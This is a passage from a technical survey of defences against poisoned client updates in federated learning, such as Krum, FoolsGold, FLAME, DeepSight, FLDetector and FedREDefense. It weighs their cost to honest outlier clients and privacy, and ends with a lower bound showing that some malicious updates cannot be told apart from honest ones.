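The geometric median minimizes the weighted sum of distances to the updates. Squaring the distances would give the mean. Without the square, a remote update pulls no harder than a nearby one of the same weight. No formula gives the geometric median directly, so *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) approximates it with a smoothed version of Weiszfeld's algorithm. The server starts from a guess, divides each client's weight by its distance from the guess, takes the weighted average as its next guess, and repeats. On the five example values, the guess moves from 2.86 to 1.61 to 1.25 and eventually to 1.1,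 because with one parameter the geometric median is the ordinary median. On real updates, three to five repetitions gave a good answer. Because each repetition only computes a weighted average, the method can run under secure aggregation, with about three times the communication.

The geometric median tolerates corrupted clients as long as they carry less than half of the total weight. But Pillutla and colleagues weight clients by their self-reported dataset sizes, so one client that exaggerated enough could carry half the weight alone. Equal weights remove that risk. In tests on handwritten characters, with corrupted clients training on colour-inverted images, the geometric median beat averaging for a linear model but did only about as well as averaging for a small neural network. When corrupted clients instead chose updates that reversed the average, averaging nearly always diverged, while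 the geometric median still converged.

### Krum

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one client's update and discards the rest. Two colluding attackers can defeat the more obvious rule of choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose three honest clients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, one attacker sends 100, and the other sends 25.75, the average of all five values. The rule selects 25.75 because the total squared distance is smallest at the average, which the value of 100 has moved far from the honest updates.

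Krum therefore ignores distant updates. The server computes the squared distance between every pair and gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to its $K - f - 2$ nearest neighbours $\mathcal{N}_i$:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

Krum selects the update with the lowest score. If five clients send the values 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.3 and 10, and one attacker is suspected, each value's score is the sum of its squared distances to the two nearest other values. The scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.05, 0.13 and 154.9, so Krum selects 1.0.

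The guarantee requires $K > 2f + 2$, which allows up to 8 attackers among 20 clients. Each update then has more than $f$ neighbours, so a malicious update's neighbours must include honest ones, and it can be selected only if it is close to them. The proof also assumes that honest updates all come from one distribution and aren't too noisy. The noise limit is quite demanding. By Blanchard and colleagues' formula, with 20 clients and 5 suspected attackers, the true gradient must be more than 11 times as long as the typical error in one client's gradient. Gradients usually shrink as training goes on, so the condition gets harder to meet.

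*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a bound for a slightly altered Krum that holds whenever fewer than half of the $K$ clients are attackers. With $f$ attackers, the squared error is at most $6\left(1 + \frac{f}{K-2f}\right)$ times the variance among honest updates. For 20 clients, that factor is 9 with 5 attackers and 33 with 9. The server still has to estimate $f$, and *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) analyses Krum when that estimate is wrong. A common variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, so less of the honest clients' work is discarded.

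| Rule | Result for 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.3, 10 | Malicious clients tolerated | Server's work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.86 | None | $Kd$ |
| Norm clipping, $M = 2$ | 1.26 | No fixed limit; influence at most $fM/K$ | $Kd$ |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.1 | Fewer than half | $Kd$ |
| Trimmed mean | 1.13 | Up to the share trimmed at each end, below half | $Kd \log K$ |
| Geometric median | 1.1 | Less than half of the total weight | $Kd$ per repetition |
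| Krum | 1.0 | Fewer than $(K-2)/2$ | $K^2(d + \log K)$ |

### If the outlier is honest

Now suppose the 10 came from the referral centre, and the parameter raises the model's estimate of the rare disease. All five clients are honest, so the mean of 2.86 is the right answer. The medians, the trimmed mean and Krum all give between 1.0 and 1.13. The other four clients alone would average 1.075, so these methods give about the same result as if the referral centre had not joined.

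Taking the median of each coordinate can discard every client's contribution. If three clients with different specialities send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median of each coordinate is zero and the model doesn't change. Averaging would apply a third of each client's update.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured this kind of accuracy loss in digit classification with no attackers. Some digits were much rarer than others, and each client held different data. Averaging reached 98.75 per cent accuracy, compared with 89.90 for Krum, 82.60 for the geometric median and 80.36 for the coordinate-wise median.

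### Limiting influence and excluding clients

Norm clipping applies the same limit to every client's update and does not identify malicious clients. Krum uses one client's update and excludes the rest. The median and trimmed mean fall between these two approaches because they can ignore a client's value for one parameter and use its value for the next, without labelling the client as malicious.

Excluding clients can remove an attack completely, and if clients return, the server can keep a record of those it excluded. But the server may exclude an honest client by mistake. Limiting the influence of each update avoids the decision to exclude, but it lets an attacker who stays under the limit push the model in the same direction round after round.

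If the server can judge updates only by their length, shortening those longer than $M$ seems better than ignoring them. Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows $M$ will stay within it, so both rules constrain that attacker equally. But shortening lets honest clients with long updates keep some influence. In the example, clipping at 2 gives the referral centre a little influence, and the result is 1.26.

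Karimireddy and colleagues tested a refinement, centred clipping, which limits each update's distance from a guess $v$ of the average instead of its distance from zero:

$$v + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - v)\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\|\Delta_k - v\|}\right)$$

The radius $\tau$ serves the same purpose as $M$. In the same test without attackers, centred clipping reached 98.78 per cent, as good as averaging. The geometric median lost 16 points, even though it also gives every client some weight. So including every client isn't enough; a rule must also let an honest outlier keep a meaningful share of its influence.

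### Judging by direction

Some defences compare where updates point and disregard their length. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two updates:

$$\cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_j) = \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_j}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_j\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It depends only on direction, so an attacker can't change it by enlarging an update, but it also can't reveal the enlargement. Two updates that point the same way count as identical even if one has length 1 and the other has length 10. A defence that relies on direction therefore usually needs some limit on length as well.

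Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, compared client updates to defend against sybils, fake clients under one attacker's control. If joining is easy, an attacker can create as many sybils as it likes, so a majority of clients may not represent a majority of people. In their demonstration, each of ten honest clients held data for a different digit. One sybil with 1s labelled as 7s made the model misread 35.9 per cent of 1s as 7s. Two sybils raised that to 96.2 per cent, because they outnumbered the only honest client with 1s.

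Their defence, FoolsGold, looks for clients that are too alike. Sybils pursue one goal, so their updates should resemble one another more than honest clients' updates do. The full procedure has four steps:

1. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far, since random sampling can hide a resemblance in any single round.
2. It computes the cosine similarity of every pair of totals, concentrating on influential parameters in the output layer, and notes each client's highest similarity to anyone else.
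3. It scales down the similarity between two clients for the one with the lower highest similarity. This "pardoning" protects an honest client that happens to resemble a sybil.
4. It gives each client a weight of one minus its highest remaining similarity, rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and pushes them towards 0 or 1.

Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.99 with each other and 0.3 with an honest client. Pardoning reduces the honest client's similarity to $0.3 \times 0.3/0.99 \approx 0.09$. The honest client's weight starts at 0.91 and ends at 1, and each sybil's weight starts at 0.01 and ends at 0.

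FoolsGold still worked when 990 sybils faced 10 honest clients, a ratio that would defeat any defence relying on an honest majority. It doesn't need an estimate of the number of attackers, but it does need at least one honest client with examples of each class. It did worst against a lone attacker, because it had no similar malicious updates to compare, and Fung and colleagues recommend pairing it with a defence such as Multi-Krum. In one test on network traffic, it penalised an honest client that it had wrongly identified as colluding with the attacker. Attackers who know the method can also make their updates look different from one another by adding noise that cancels out when the updates are summed.

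Comparing every pair of updates takes time proportional to $K^2$, and *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes that storing every client's history also takes memory. But Fung and colleagues switched the history off in their main experiments, so the method doesn't depend on it entirely.

### FLAME, and two meanings of similarity

FLAME uses similarity in the opposite way. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, designed it against backdoors and assumed that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. It combines exclusion with limits:

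1. The server computes the cosine distance (one minus the similarity) between every pair of local models. It then uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points, to look for a cluster of at least $K/2 + 1$ clients, and excludes everyone outside it.
2. It measures how far every client's model moved from the previous shared model and takes the median distance, $S_t$. Excluded clients count here too, so that the median still falls within the honest range if the first step removed honest clients by mistake.
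3. It shortens the remaining updates to at most $S_t$ and averages them with equal weights.
4. It adds random noise to every parameter, with a standard deviation proportional to $S_t$.

Earlier defences sorted updates into two clusters and rejected the smaller one. This discards honest clients even when nobody is attacking, and it can fail when attackers plant several different backdoors at once, because some malicious updates may end up in the honest cluster. FLAME treats every update outside the majority as an outlier, however many groups there are. Nguyen and colleagues, who developed FLAME, acknowledge that an attacker can control both the angle and the length of an update well enough to escape detection. Filtering is meant to remove only the most damaging updates, while clipping and noise limit the effect of the rest. They prove that the noise suffices for linear models, but rely on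 experiments for neural networks.

Later designs have kept the majority cluster. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) first reduces the models to fewer dimensions, because distances become less informative with very many parameters. It also uses a separate pretrained model, so it does not rely on updates alone.

FLAME and FoolsGold can treat the same update in opposite ways. If two hospitals in one city send nearly identical updates, FLAME would count the similarity as agreement and FoolsGold would count it as a sign of collusion. The referral centre's unusual update would probably fall outside FLAME's cluster, but FoolsGold would give it full weight, as it would a lone attacker's. FLAME suits a group whose honest members hold similar data and where fake identities are hard to create. FoolsGold suits a group whose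 honest members hold different data and where the main danger is one attacker posing as many clients. The server can't confirm either set of conditions from a single round of updates. A defence used under the wrong conditions can remove the honest clients, as Fung and colleagues observed with Multi-Krum when honest updates varied widely and the sybils' updates didn't.

CosDefense compares each client's update with the shared model instead of with other clients' updates. Yaldiz, Zhang and Avestimehr (2023), in *Secure Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering*, noticed that honest updates became less aligned with the model's existing weights as training went on, while malicious updates in their tests stayed closely aligned and held the model in place. The server computes the cosine similarity between the last layer of each update and that of the shared model.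 It ignores the sign, rescales the scores from 0 to 1, and excludes every client whose score is at or above the mean.

CosDefense ended at 83.37 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits in a test that sampled 10 of 100 clients per round, with 30 per cent of clients attacking from round 200. A median with clipping reached 19.29 per cent. Krum reached 9.8 per cent, no better than guessing, even though it was given the true number of attackers. But CosDefense excludes clients whose scores are above the mean, so unless all scores are equal, it excludes at least one client in every round, including rounds with no attack.

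### Learning how alike honest clients are

GShield offers one way around the disagreement over similarity: measure how similar honest clients normally are, and reject updates that are either more or less similar than that. Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, published the design in December 2025. It starts with a few "safe rounds", during which it assumes that nobody attacks. In each, the server compares the last-layer gradients by cosine similarity, splits the clients into two clusters and treats the denser one as normal. From that cluster it estimates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the similarity scores. After the safe rounds, it accepts client $i$ only if

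$$\frac{|\text{sim}_i - \mu|}{\sigma} \le z_\alpha$$

where $z_\alpha$ is a fixed threshold. If $\mu$ is 0.6, $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the threshold is 2, the server accepts scores between 0.4 and 0.8.

Sameera and colleagues simulated 50 clients with heterogeneous data, half of which contributed to each round. Between 5 and 25 per cent of clients relabelled one class as another, starting after 5, 10 or 15 safe rounds. The main measure was source-class recall, the share of examples from the attacked class that the model still classified correctly. GShield's largest gains came on one of two network-intrusion datasets (the paper's text and table disagree about which). With 5 safe rounds and 5 per cent attackers, GShield's recall was 79.5 per cent, against 36.2 for FLAME, 36.1 for Krum, 35.3 for the median and 14.6 for the trimmed mean. With 25 per cent attackers, GShield's recall was 76.8 per cent,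 and every other method's was below 1 per cent.

The gaps on images were much smaller. With 5 safe rounds and 25 per cent attackers, the model recognised 92.3 per cent of the attacked class in a set of clothing pictures with GShield and 88.8 per cent with the trimmed mean. The intrusion results are also erratic. Krum's recall was 36 per cent with 5 per cent attackers but 60 per cent with 10 per cent. The paper does not report how much the results varied across repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of GShield's advantage in the intrusion results is reliable.

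GShield took 0.355 seconds to process a round of clothing-image updates. Krum took 0.705 and FLAME 1.859, while the median and trimmed mean each took about 0.02.

GShield needs no clean dataset, but its weak point is that it relies on the first five rounds being free of attackers, which can't be confirmed from the updates alone. A malicious client that took part from the start would help to define what counts as normal. The tests did not cover that case, and Sameera and colleagues leave adaptive and colluding attackers to future work.

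## Judging updates by the training and history they imply

The comparisons in the previous section treat an update as a point in space and ignore what each number does in the network. But the server can judge a client by the changes in a classifier's output layer, which show roughly which labels the client trained on. It can also compare an update with the same client's earlier ones, or try to find out whether the client did any training. In principle, none of this requires honest clients to resemble one another, which should help a hospital whose patients are unusual.

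### DeepSight

*DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) looks for signs that a client's training data was concentrated on one label. An attacker who trains on only a few backdoor examples produces a weak backdoor, which clipping and averaging remove. Training on many examples makes the backdoor stronger but concentrates the data on one label. In the paper's main example, the attacker wants a phone keyboard to suggest "delicious" after a particular phrase, so that word makes up a large share of the attacker's labels, even though the model's vocabulary has 50,000 words.

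The server first measures how much each output neuron (the unit that scores one class) changed. If $\Delta b_i$ is the change in neuron $i$'s bias and $\Delta w_{i,h}$ the change in its weight from unit $h$ of the layer below, the neuron's update energy is

$$E_i = |\Delta b_i| + \sum_h |\Delta w_{i,h}|$$

Training adjusts a neuron most strongly on examples that carry its label, so frequent labels tend to have high energies. The server then squares each energy and divides by the total over all $P$ classes:

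$$C_i = \frac{E_i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{P} E_j^2}$$

Squaring exaggerates the differences between classes. Dividing removes the effect of the update's length, so an attacker who enlarges an update thirtyfold doesn't change the values. Finally, the server counts the neurons whose value exceeds a threshold, which is the largest $C_i$ multiplied by the larger of 0.01 and $1/P$.

Suppose there are three classes, so the threshold is a third of the largest normalised square. Energies of 8, 1 and 1 give normalised squares of 0.970, 0.015 and 0.015, and only one neuron exceeds the threshold of 0.323. Energies of 4, 3 and 3 give 0.471, 0.265 and 0.265, and all three neurons exceed the threshold of 0.157. The server labels an update suspicious if its count of neurons above the threshold is less than half the median count for the round. If most clients have a count of three, the cut-off is 1.5, and the server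 labels the first update suspicious because its count is one.

These labels are sometimes wrong, so DeepSight also groups clients that seem to have similar data and lets each group vote. It forms the groups using three signals. The first two are the normalised energies and the cosine similarity between changes in the output biases. The third compares how the clients' models behave on 20,000 random inputs, because the server has no real examples. For each class, the server divides the client model's predicted probability by the shared model's, and averages this ratio over all the inputs. The predictions themselves are meaningless, but training mostly on one label raises that label's probability on almost any input.

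The server repeats the random-input test with three sets of inputs and clusters the clients separately by each result, using the same algorithm as FLAME. Two clients are at distance 0 if they land in the same cluster and 1 if they don't. The server averages the three random-input distances, then averages that figure with the distances from the other two signals. If one random-input test separates two clients and no other test or signal does, their combined distance is $\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{3} + 0 + 0\right) \approx 0.11$. The server clusters the clients again by these combined distances and removes any cluster in which at least a third of the updates are suspicious. Rieger and colleagues set this threshold below one half because the first step is more likely to miss a poisoned update than to flag an honest one. The server clips the remaining updates to the median length and averages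 them.

In a test on Reddit posts, DeepSight reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100 per cent to zero without lowering the model's ordinary accuracy, and every client it excluded was malicious. FLGuard, an earlier version of FLAME, also stopped the backdoor, but only a fifth of the updates it excluded were malicious.

The filter and the clipping both matter. On network traffic from smart-home devices, filtering alone stopped the simplest backdoor, while clipping alone left it with a success rate of 87.5 per cent. When the attackers combined 13 malicious behaviours in one backdoor, their data became varied enough that filtering made almost no difference. Clipping alone cut that backdoor's success rate from 43.9 to 11.5 per cent, and the two together cut it to 1.1 per cent.

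Rieger and colleagues prove that changing an update's length doesn't affect the count, and their experiments support the link between energies and label frequencies. But inferring malice from concentrated labels relies on a guess about how attackers behave. The count is also useless when a model has only two outputs. With softmax, each example pushes the two scores by equal amounts in opposite directions, so under ordinary gradient training both neurons have the same energy and the count is always two. In the chest-scan example, where the outputs were "rare disease" and "anything else", the referral centre and the client with false labels would both have the same count as every other client.

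### The honest client with one class

Suppose instead that the model distinguishes ten diagnoses and that one clinic treats only one of them. A new model gives each diagnosis a probability of 0.1. By the label formula given earlier, the clinic's first gradient is $-0.9$ for the bias of its own class and $0.1$ for each of the other nine, and the weights change in the same proportions. The squares are 0.81 and 0.01. The threshold is a tenth of the largest, or 0.081, so only the clinic's own class exceeds it and the count is one. If the typical hospital has a count of eight, the cut-off is four and DeepSight labels the clinic suspicious. The vote could still keep the clinic's update, but only if the clustering put it with enough unsuspicious clients. The clustering is meant to group clients with similar data, and no other client has data like the clinic's, so DeepSight would probably exclude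 it.

Rieger and colleagues discuss a related case, in which every client holds a single class, as phones might if each stored only its owner's face. They suspect that federated learning isn't the best method for this case, but tested it with small photographs and 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The filter flagged no honest clients, because every client's count was low, which lowered the median and therefore the cut-off. It caught no attackers either. Clipping was entirely responsible for reducing the backdoor's success rate from 100 per cent to zero. The model's accuracy was 91.9 per cent, compared with 76.6 with no defence and 92.2 with no attack.

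This is good evidence for clipping, but it doesn't cover the clinic's case, because one specialist joins a group of generalists there and the median stays high.

DeepSight also raises a privacy problem for the clinic, because it relies on updates leaking label frequencies. The server estimates how concentrated each hospital's diagnoses are in every round to decide which hospitals to trust, and a hospital may well regard that information as confidential. Hiding the output layer's changes would also hide the energies, counts and bias similarities computed from them, so a hospital can't conceal its label frequencies and still let the server check them this way.

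Rieger and colleagues argue that DeepSight offers no less privacy than federated averaging, since the final model still mixes everyone's contributions. The argument is partly right, because a server that runs plain averaging already receives each update. But plain averaging would work just as well if the server saw only the sum of the updates, while DeepSight has to inspect them individually. Rieger and colleagues leave a version compatible with secure aggregation to future work.

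In *Two Heads Are Better than One*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare both the clients' weights and their models' hidden layers, after finding that honest updates spread towards malicious ones when clients' data differ. But their server runs the models on a small set of its own real samples, which an update-only defence doesn't have.

### Predicting a client's next update

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, compare each client with its own past. If an honest client calculates one gradient per round on all its data, its gradient changes only because the shared model has moved. The mean value theorem gives the size of the change:

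$$g_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + H_i^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $g_i^t$ is client $i$'s gradient in round $t$. $H_i^t$ is the client's Hessian, averaged along the path between the two models. (The Hessian is a matrix that describes how quickly the gradient changes as each parameter changes.)

Suppose a model has one parameter and $H = 2$. A client's last gradient was 3, and the parameter has since fallen by 0.5. The server predicts $3 + 2 \times (-0.5) = 2$, which is what an honest client sends. A sign-flipping client with the same data would have sent −3 last time and would send −2 now. The server predicts $-3 - 1 = -4$ from that client's last gradient, so the prediction is wrong by 2.

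The server doesn't have any client's Hessian, so FLDetector estimates a single one for all clients from how the combined update changed as the shared model moved over the past ten rounds. The server measures the distance between each client's predicted and actual updates, divides it by the sum of all the clients' distances, and averages the result over ten rounds to get a suspicion score. If the scores fall into more than one group, the server splits the clients into two groups, removes the group with the higher scores, and restarts training without it.

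Zhang and colleagues tested FLDetector on characters handwritten by 300 people, with 28 per cent of clients malicious. It detected every malicious client in all four kinds of attack. It flagged no honest clients when the server combined updates with a median, but up to 20 per cent of them when the server used plain averaging. Under an untargeted attack, the median alone produced a model with 14.3 per cent accuracy. Removing the detected clients raised accuracy to 63.2 per cent, close to the 64.4 per cent reached without an attack.

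The theorem shows that an honest client's expected score is lower than an attacker's, but only when clients hold IID data, the server takes a plain average, and attackers flip the sign of their true update in every round. The experiments also had every client take part in every round, which does not happen when the clients are phones.

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *FedREDefense*, later tested FLDetector on more heterogeneous data. Gong had also co-written the FLDetector paper, so the test was unlikely to be biased against it. FLDetector did well against three attacks but missed every attacker in the other four on all three of their image datasets. On one of those datasets, it also flagged every honest client under those four attacks, so it misclassified all 100 clients. Xie and colleagues explain that some attacks produce updates that are steadier from round to round than honest ones, especially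 when clients' data differ widely.

The equation holds for any client that computes a true gradient on fixed data, whether or not the labels are correct. A client that relabels its pneumonia scans and then trains normally is therefore as consistent as an honest hospital. An honest hospital may become inconsistent when it buys a new scanner or opens a new ward, because its data changes. An inconsistent history is evidence that something changed, but the server has to guess whether the cause was an attack.

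An earlier defence, attestedFL, relied on the same kind of evidence. Al Mallah, López and colleagues (2021) described it in *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation*. The first test checks whether a client's model moves closer to the shared model over time, and the second checks whether its successive models point in increasingly similar directions, as both should if the client is really training. A third test requires the server to hold some data. On trip records from ten travellers, the first test raised accuracy under attack by an average of 41 per cent and the second by 45 per cent. However, the paper's text and formula are inconsistent about which side of the first test's threshold leads to rejection. Al Mallah and colleagues accept that a client that always agrees with the shared model will pass, since such a client doesn't disrupt training.

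### Watching reported losses

The server could avoid inspecting updates for this purpose by asking each client for its training loss. Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, proposed this in January 2026. If client $i$ reports a loss of $\ell_i^t$ in round $t$, the server computes the relative change

$$\delta_i^t = \frac{|\ell_i^t - \ell_i^{t-1}|}{\ell_i^{t-1} + \epsilon}$$

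where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A loss that jumps from 0.5 to 1.5 has changed by 200 per cent, which may indicate poisoning. A loss that stays at 0.8 while there is still plenty to learn may indicate a client that isn't training. In either case, the server reduces the client's weight for a fixed number of rounds and then restores it if nothing else looks wrong. This memory should stop an attacker from alternating between good and bad rounds, and no client is permanently excluded.

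The client chooses what loss to report, so an attacker can send a poisoned update with a smoothly falling loss, and the server will detect nothing unusual. This also isn't strictly an update-only defence, because clients must send the loss as well as the update.

The published test doesn't settle whether the method works. It used handwritten digits and five clients, one of which falsified its reported losses. The final model was 84 per cent accurate with the defence and 41 per cent with plain averaging. But plain averaging doesn't use reported losses, and the paper describes an attack on those reports rather than on the gradients. Bhaskar and colleagues don't explain how a false report alone could have lowered accuracy so much. The test does show that the server can detect erratic reports, but a sensible attacker would have no reason to send them.

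### Could training have produced this update?

Xie and colleagues' FedREDefense judges each update separately. The server looks for a small set of made-up training examples that would produce the same update. If it finds one, it concludes that the client probably trained. If it can't, the client may have fabricated the numbers.

For each client, the server starts with ten synthetic examples made of random noise. It trains a copy of the current shared model on them for five steps and compares the resulting change, $\hat{\Delta}_i$, with the client's real update:

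$$e_i = \frac{\|\hat{\Delta}_i - \Delta_i\|^2}{\|\Delta_i\|^2}$$

The server then adjusts the synthetic examples and the learning rate to reduce this error, and repeats. An error of 0 is a perfect match, and an error of 1 is what the server would get by guessing that the update was zero. Honest clients typically scored between 0 and 0.3, and attackers between 0.7 and 1. Xie and colleagues set the threshold at 0.6. To save time, the server stops searching as soon as the error falls below the threshold, and in later rounds it starts from the client's previous synthetic examples.

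This is very close to gradient inversion but less ambitious, since ten examples that reproduce an update needn't resemble any of the client's records.

In tests of seven attacks on three sets of images, FedREDefense detected every attacker and flagged no honest client, even when 72 of 100 clients were malicious and when clients' data were extremely different. Because it doesn't compare clients with one another, an unusual client is at no disadvantage. The referral centre would presumably pass, since its update did come from training.

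Unfortunately, a client that labels ordinary pneumonia as the rare disease would also pass. Xie and colleagues say that FedREDefense can't detect data poisoning, because the attacker really trains on the poisoned data. In their tests, when malicious clients changed every label to the next class, accuracy on small photographs fell from 61.7 to 53.0 per cent. When those clients also enlarged their updates as far as they could without crossing the threshold, usually by a factor of less than two, accuracy fell to 47.0 per cent. Xie and colleagues don't consider this a large threat compared with the attacks that their defence removes, but a loss of almost 15 points would be serious in most applications.

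In these tests, a high error is therefore fairly strong evidence that a client didn't follow the training program. A low error suggests only that some dataset could have produced the update, and many datasets can produce nearly the same update.

### Clients that submit without training

Unlike most attackers, free-riders try to send updates that look ordinary. A free-rider might take the shared model's change from the previous round, add some noise, and return it as its own work. Fraboni and colleagues point out that a search for outliers will miss an update designed to match the shared model. If several free-riders skip the noise, their identical updates expose them, as *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* notes, but adding noise is easy.

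*Free-riders in Federated Learning* introduced the first detector, STD-DAGMM, which trains a neural network to compress the clients' updates and looks for any that don't fit the overall pattern. Recasens, Horváth and colleagues (2024) observe in *FRIDA* that its memory use grows with both the size of the model and the number of clients, which makes it impractical for all but small networks. Simpler detectors check the length of each update or the spread of its values, but a careful free-rider can imitate both.

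FRIDA replaces these indirect signs with privacy attacks. The server uses one of them, membership inference, to check whether a client trained at all. In each round, it sends every client the same 100 examples, called canaries, to include in its training. In one version of the test, the server then checks the returned model's loss on the canaries, which should be low if the client trained on them.

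Another version relies on the fact that the gradients of different examples are almost perpendicular in very large models. If an update is the average of 400 perpendicular gradients of equal length, its cosine similarity with each of them is $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$. Its similarity with the gradient of an example that the client didn't use is about zero. The difference is small, but the server can look for it in 100 canaries at once.

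The canary tests require the server to have some data and the clients to cooperate, and a client could pass them by training only on the canaries. FRIDA's other two tests avoid both requirements by using a property inference attack. The server estimates the client's label proportions from the changes in the last layer, the previous model and the number of examples the client used. It then uses the consistency or diversity of these estimates to judge whether the update came from real data. The server needs only random noise to calibrate the attack.

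Recasens and colleagues report that FRIDA caught sophisticated free-riders that simpler statistics missed, particularly when clients held IID data. They warn that heterogeneous data can hide free-riders. They focus on free-riders that have no data, which *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) calls "anonymous". That paper calls free-riders "selfish" if they have data and computing power but withhold them. A selfish client can train honestly whenever it expects a check.

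The dependence on leakage is explicit in FRIDA, because each of its tests is an attack that a privacy-conscious client would want to defeat. Recasens and colleagues report that the property-inference tests still worked when clients added noise to protect their data, and they present this as a sign that FRIDA is compatible with privacy protection. It is also a sign that the protection was incomplete, since a server that could recognise real label proportions could still learn something about the clients' labels.

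### What the server has to remember

In plain federated averaging, the server can delete each client's update immediately after adding it to the total, but most of the defences in this section require the server to keep some information.

| Defence | What the server keeps about each client between rounds |
|---|---|
| DeepSight | Nothing |
| FLDetector | The last update and ten rounds of prediction errors |
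| attestedFL | A series of past models |
| Loss-trend monitoring | The last reported loss and a counter of recent warnings |
| FedREDefense | Ten synthetic examples, and a permanent mark if excluded |

Zhang and colleagues count only the shared model's history when they estimate FLDetector's memory use, but the prediction formula also uses every client's previous update. For McMahan and colleagues' digit-reading network, each update takes up about 6.7 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. Storing one update from each of twenty hospitals would take very little space, but doing the same for a million phones would take about 6.7 terabytes.

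The loss of privacy is harder to measure. A stored update can be stolen for as long as the server keeps it. A thief who also has the model that the client started from can then try to learn about the client's data from it, using methods that didn't exist when the client sent it. FedREDefense's synthetic examples are much smaller, but the server refines them repeatedly until they summarise what the model learns from the client's data. How well they reproduce updates doesn't show how closely they resemble real records.

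A history can also reveal more about a client than any single update. Suppose the server can estimate from one update the share of a clinic's patients who have a certain diagnosis, but only to within 15 percentage points. If the errors in different rounds are independent and the clinic's patients stay much the same, averaging the estimates from nine rounds narrows this to 5 points. The averaging relies on the client staying stable, which is also what makes its history useful for detecting attacks.

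Loss-trend monitoring stores only two numbers per client, the least of the four defences that need a history. Bhaskar and colleagues present it as a way to avoid long-term profiling, but the server must still be able to recognise a returning client.

Recasens and colleagues suggest using two servers, one to handle the clients' identities and the other to inspect their updates, so that neither could connect a suspicious or revealing update to a named client. This would add one transfer of all the updates per round and no work for the clients, but it depends on the two servers not colluding. To compare a client's updates with its earlier ones, the inspecting server would also need at least a lasting pseudonym for that client, which would let it build up the same profile without the name.

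## Why some malicious updates cannot be told from honest ones

Every defence described so far relies on a difference between malicious updates and honest ones, but sometimes there is none. An attacker can send exactly the update that an honest client with rare data would send, and the server then cannot tell the two apart by any calculation on the updates.

### Two explanations for the same updates

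Karimireddy and colleagues formalized this observation in a proof. We can apply their argument to the twenty hospitals by reducing the model to a single parameter $x$. Nineteen hospitals have the loss $x^2/2$, which is lowest at $x = 0$. The twentieth has the loss $x^2/2 - 10x$, which is lowest at $x = 10$.

If the twentieth hospital is the referral centre and everyone is honest, the model should minimise the average of all twenty losses, which is $x^2/2 - 0.5x$, so the right answer is 0.5. If the twentieth hospital is instead an attacker that behaves as if it had the referral centre's loss, the model should serve only the other nineteen, and the right answer is 0.

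The server receives the same twenty updates in both worlds, so any procedure it follows produces the same model in both. If it outputs 0.25, its error is 0.25 in either world. Any other answer has a larger error in one of them.

The general result needs two quantities. The first, $\delta$, is the share of clients that are malicious. The second, $\zeta^2$, limits how much honest clients differ. If $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of honest clients and $F$ is their average loss, then for every model $w$

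$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{k \in \mathcal{H}} \|\nabla F_k(w) - \nabla F(w)\|^2 \le \zeta^2$$

In words, $\zeta^2$ caps the average squared distance between one honest client's gradient and the honest mean. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that for any training procedure there is a set of clients for which the final model $\hat{w}$ has an expected squared gradient of order $\delta\zeta^2$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F(\hat{w})\|^2 \ge \frac{\delta\zeta^2}{4}$$

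This gradient would be zero at the best model for the honest clients, so the bound measures how far from that model the server may have to stop. For the hospitals, $\delta$ is 0.05 and we can set $\zeta^2$ to 5 (the exact spread is 4.75). The bound is then 0.0625, the square of 0.25.

More training doesn't help, because the updates match in both worlds in every round. Matching updates in one round produce the same shared model, which leads to matching updates in the next. The proof holds even if the procedure knows each client's entire loss function. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) splits the final error into a part that shrinks as clients compute more gradients and a part that persists however many they compute. The heterogeneity bound belongs to the second part.

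More data doesn't help either, although it did in Yin and colleagues' analysis of clients whose data came from one distribution. A referral centre that doubles its patient numbers still sees different kinds of patients than other hospitals do, so $\zeta^2$ stays the same.

This is a worst case, and its effect is small if few clients are malicious or if honest clients are nearly alike. It also assumes that the server has no outside knowledge. A consortium that has visited the referral centre knows whether the centre's updates are honest, but it learned this from the visit rather than from the updates.

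### How much difference is too much

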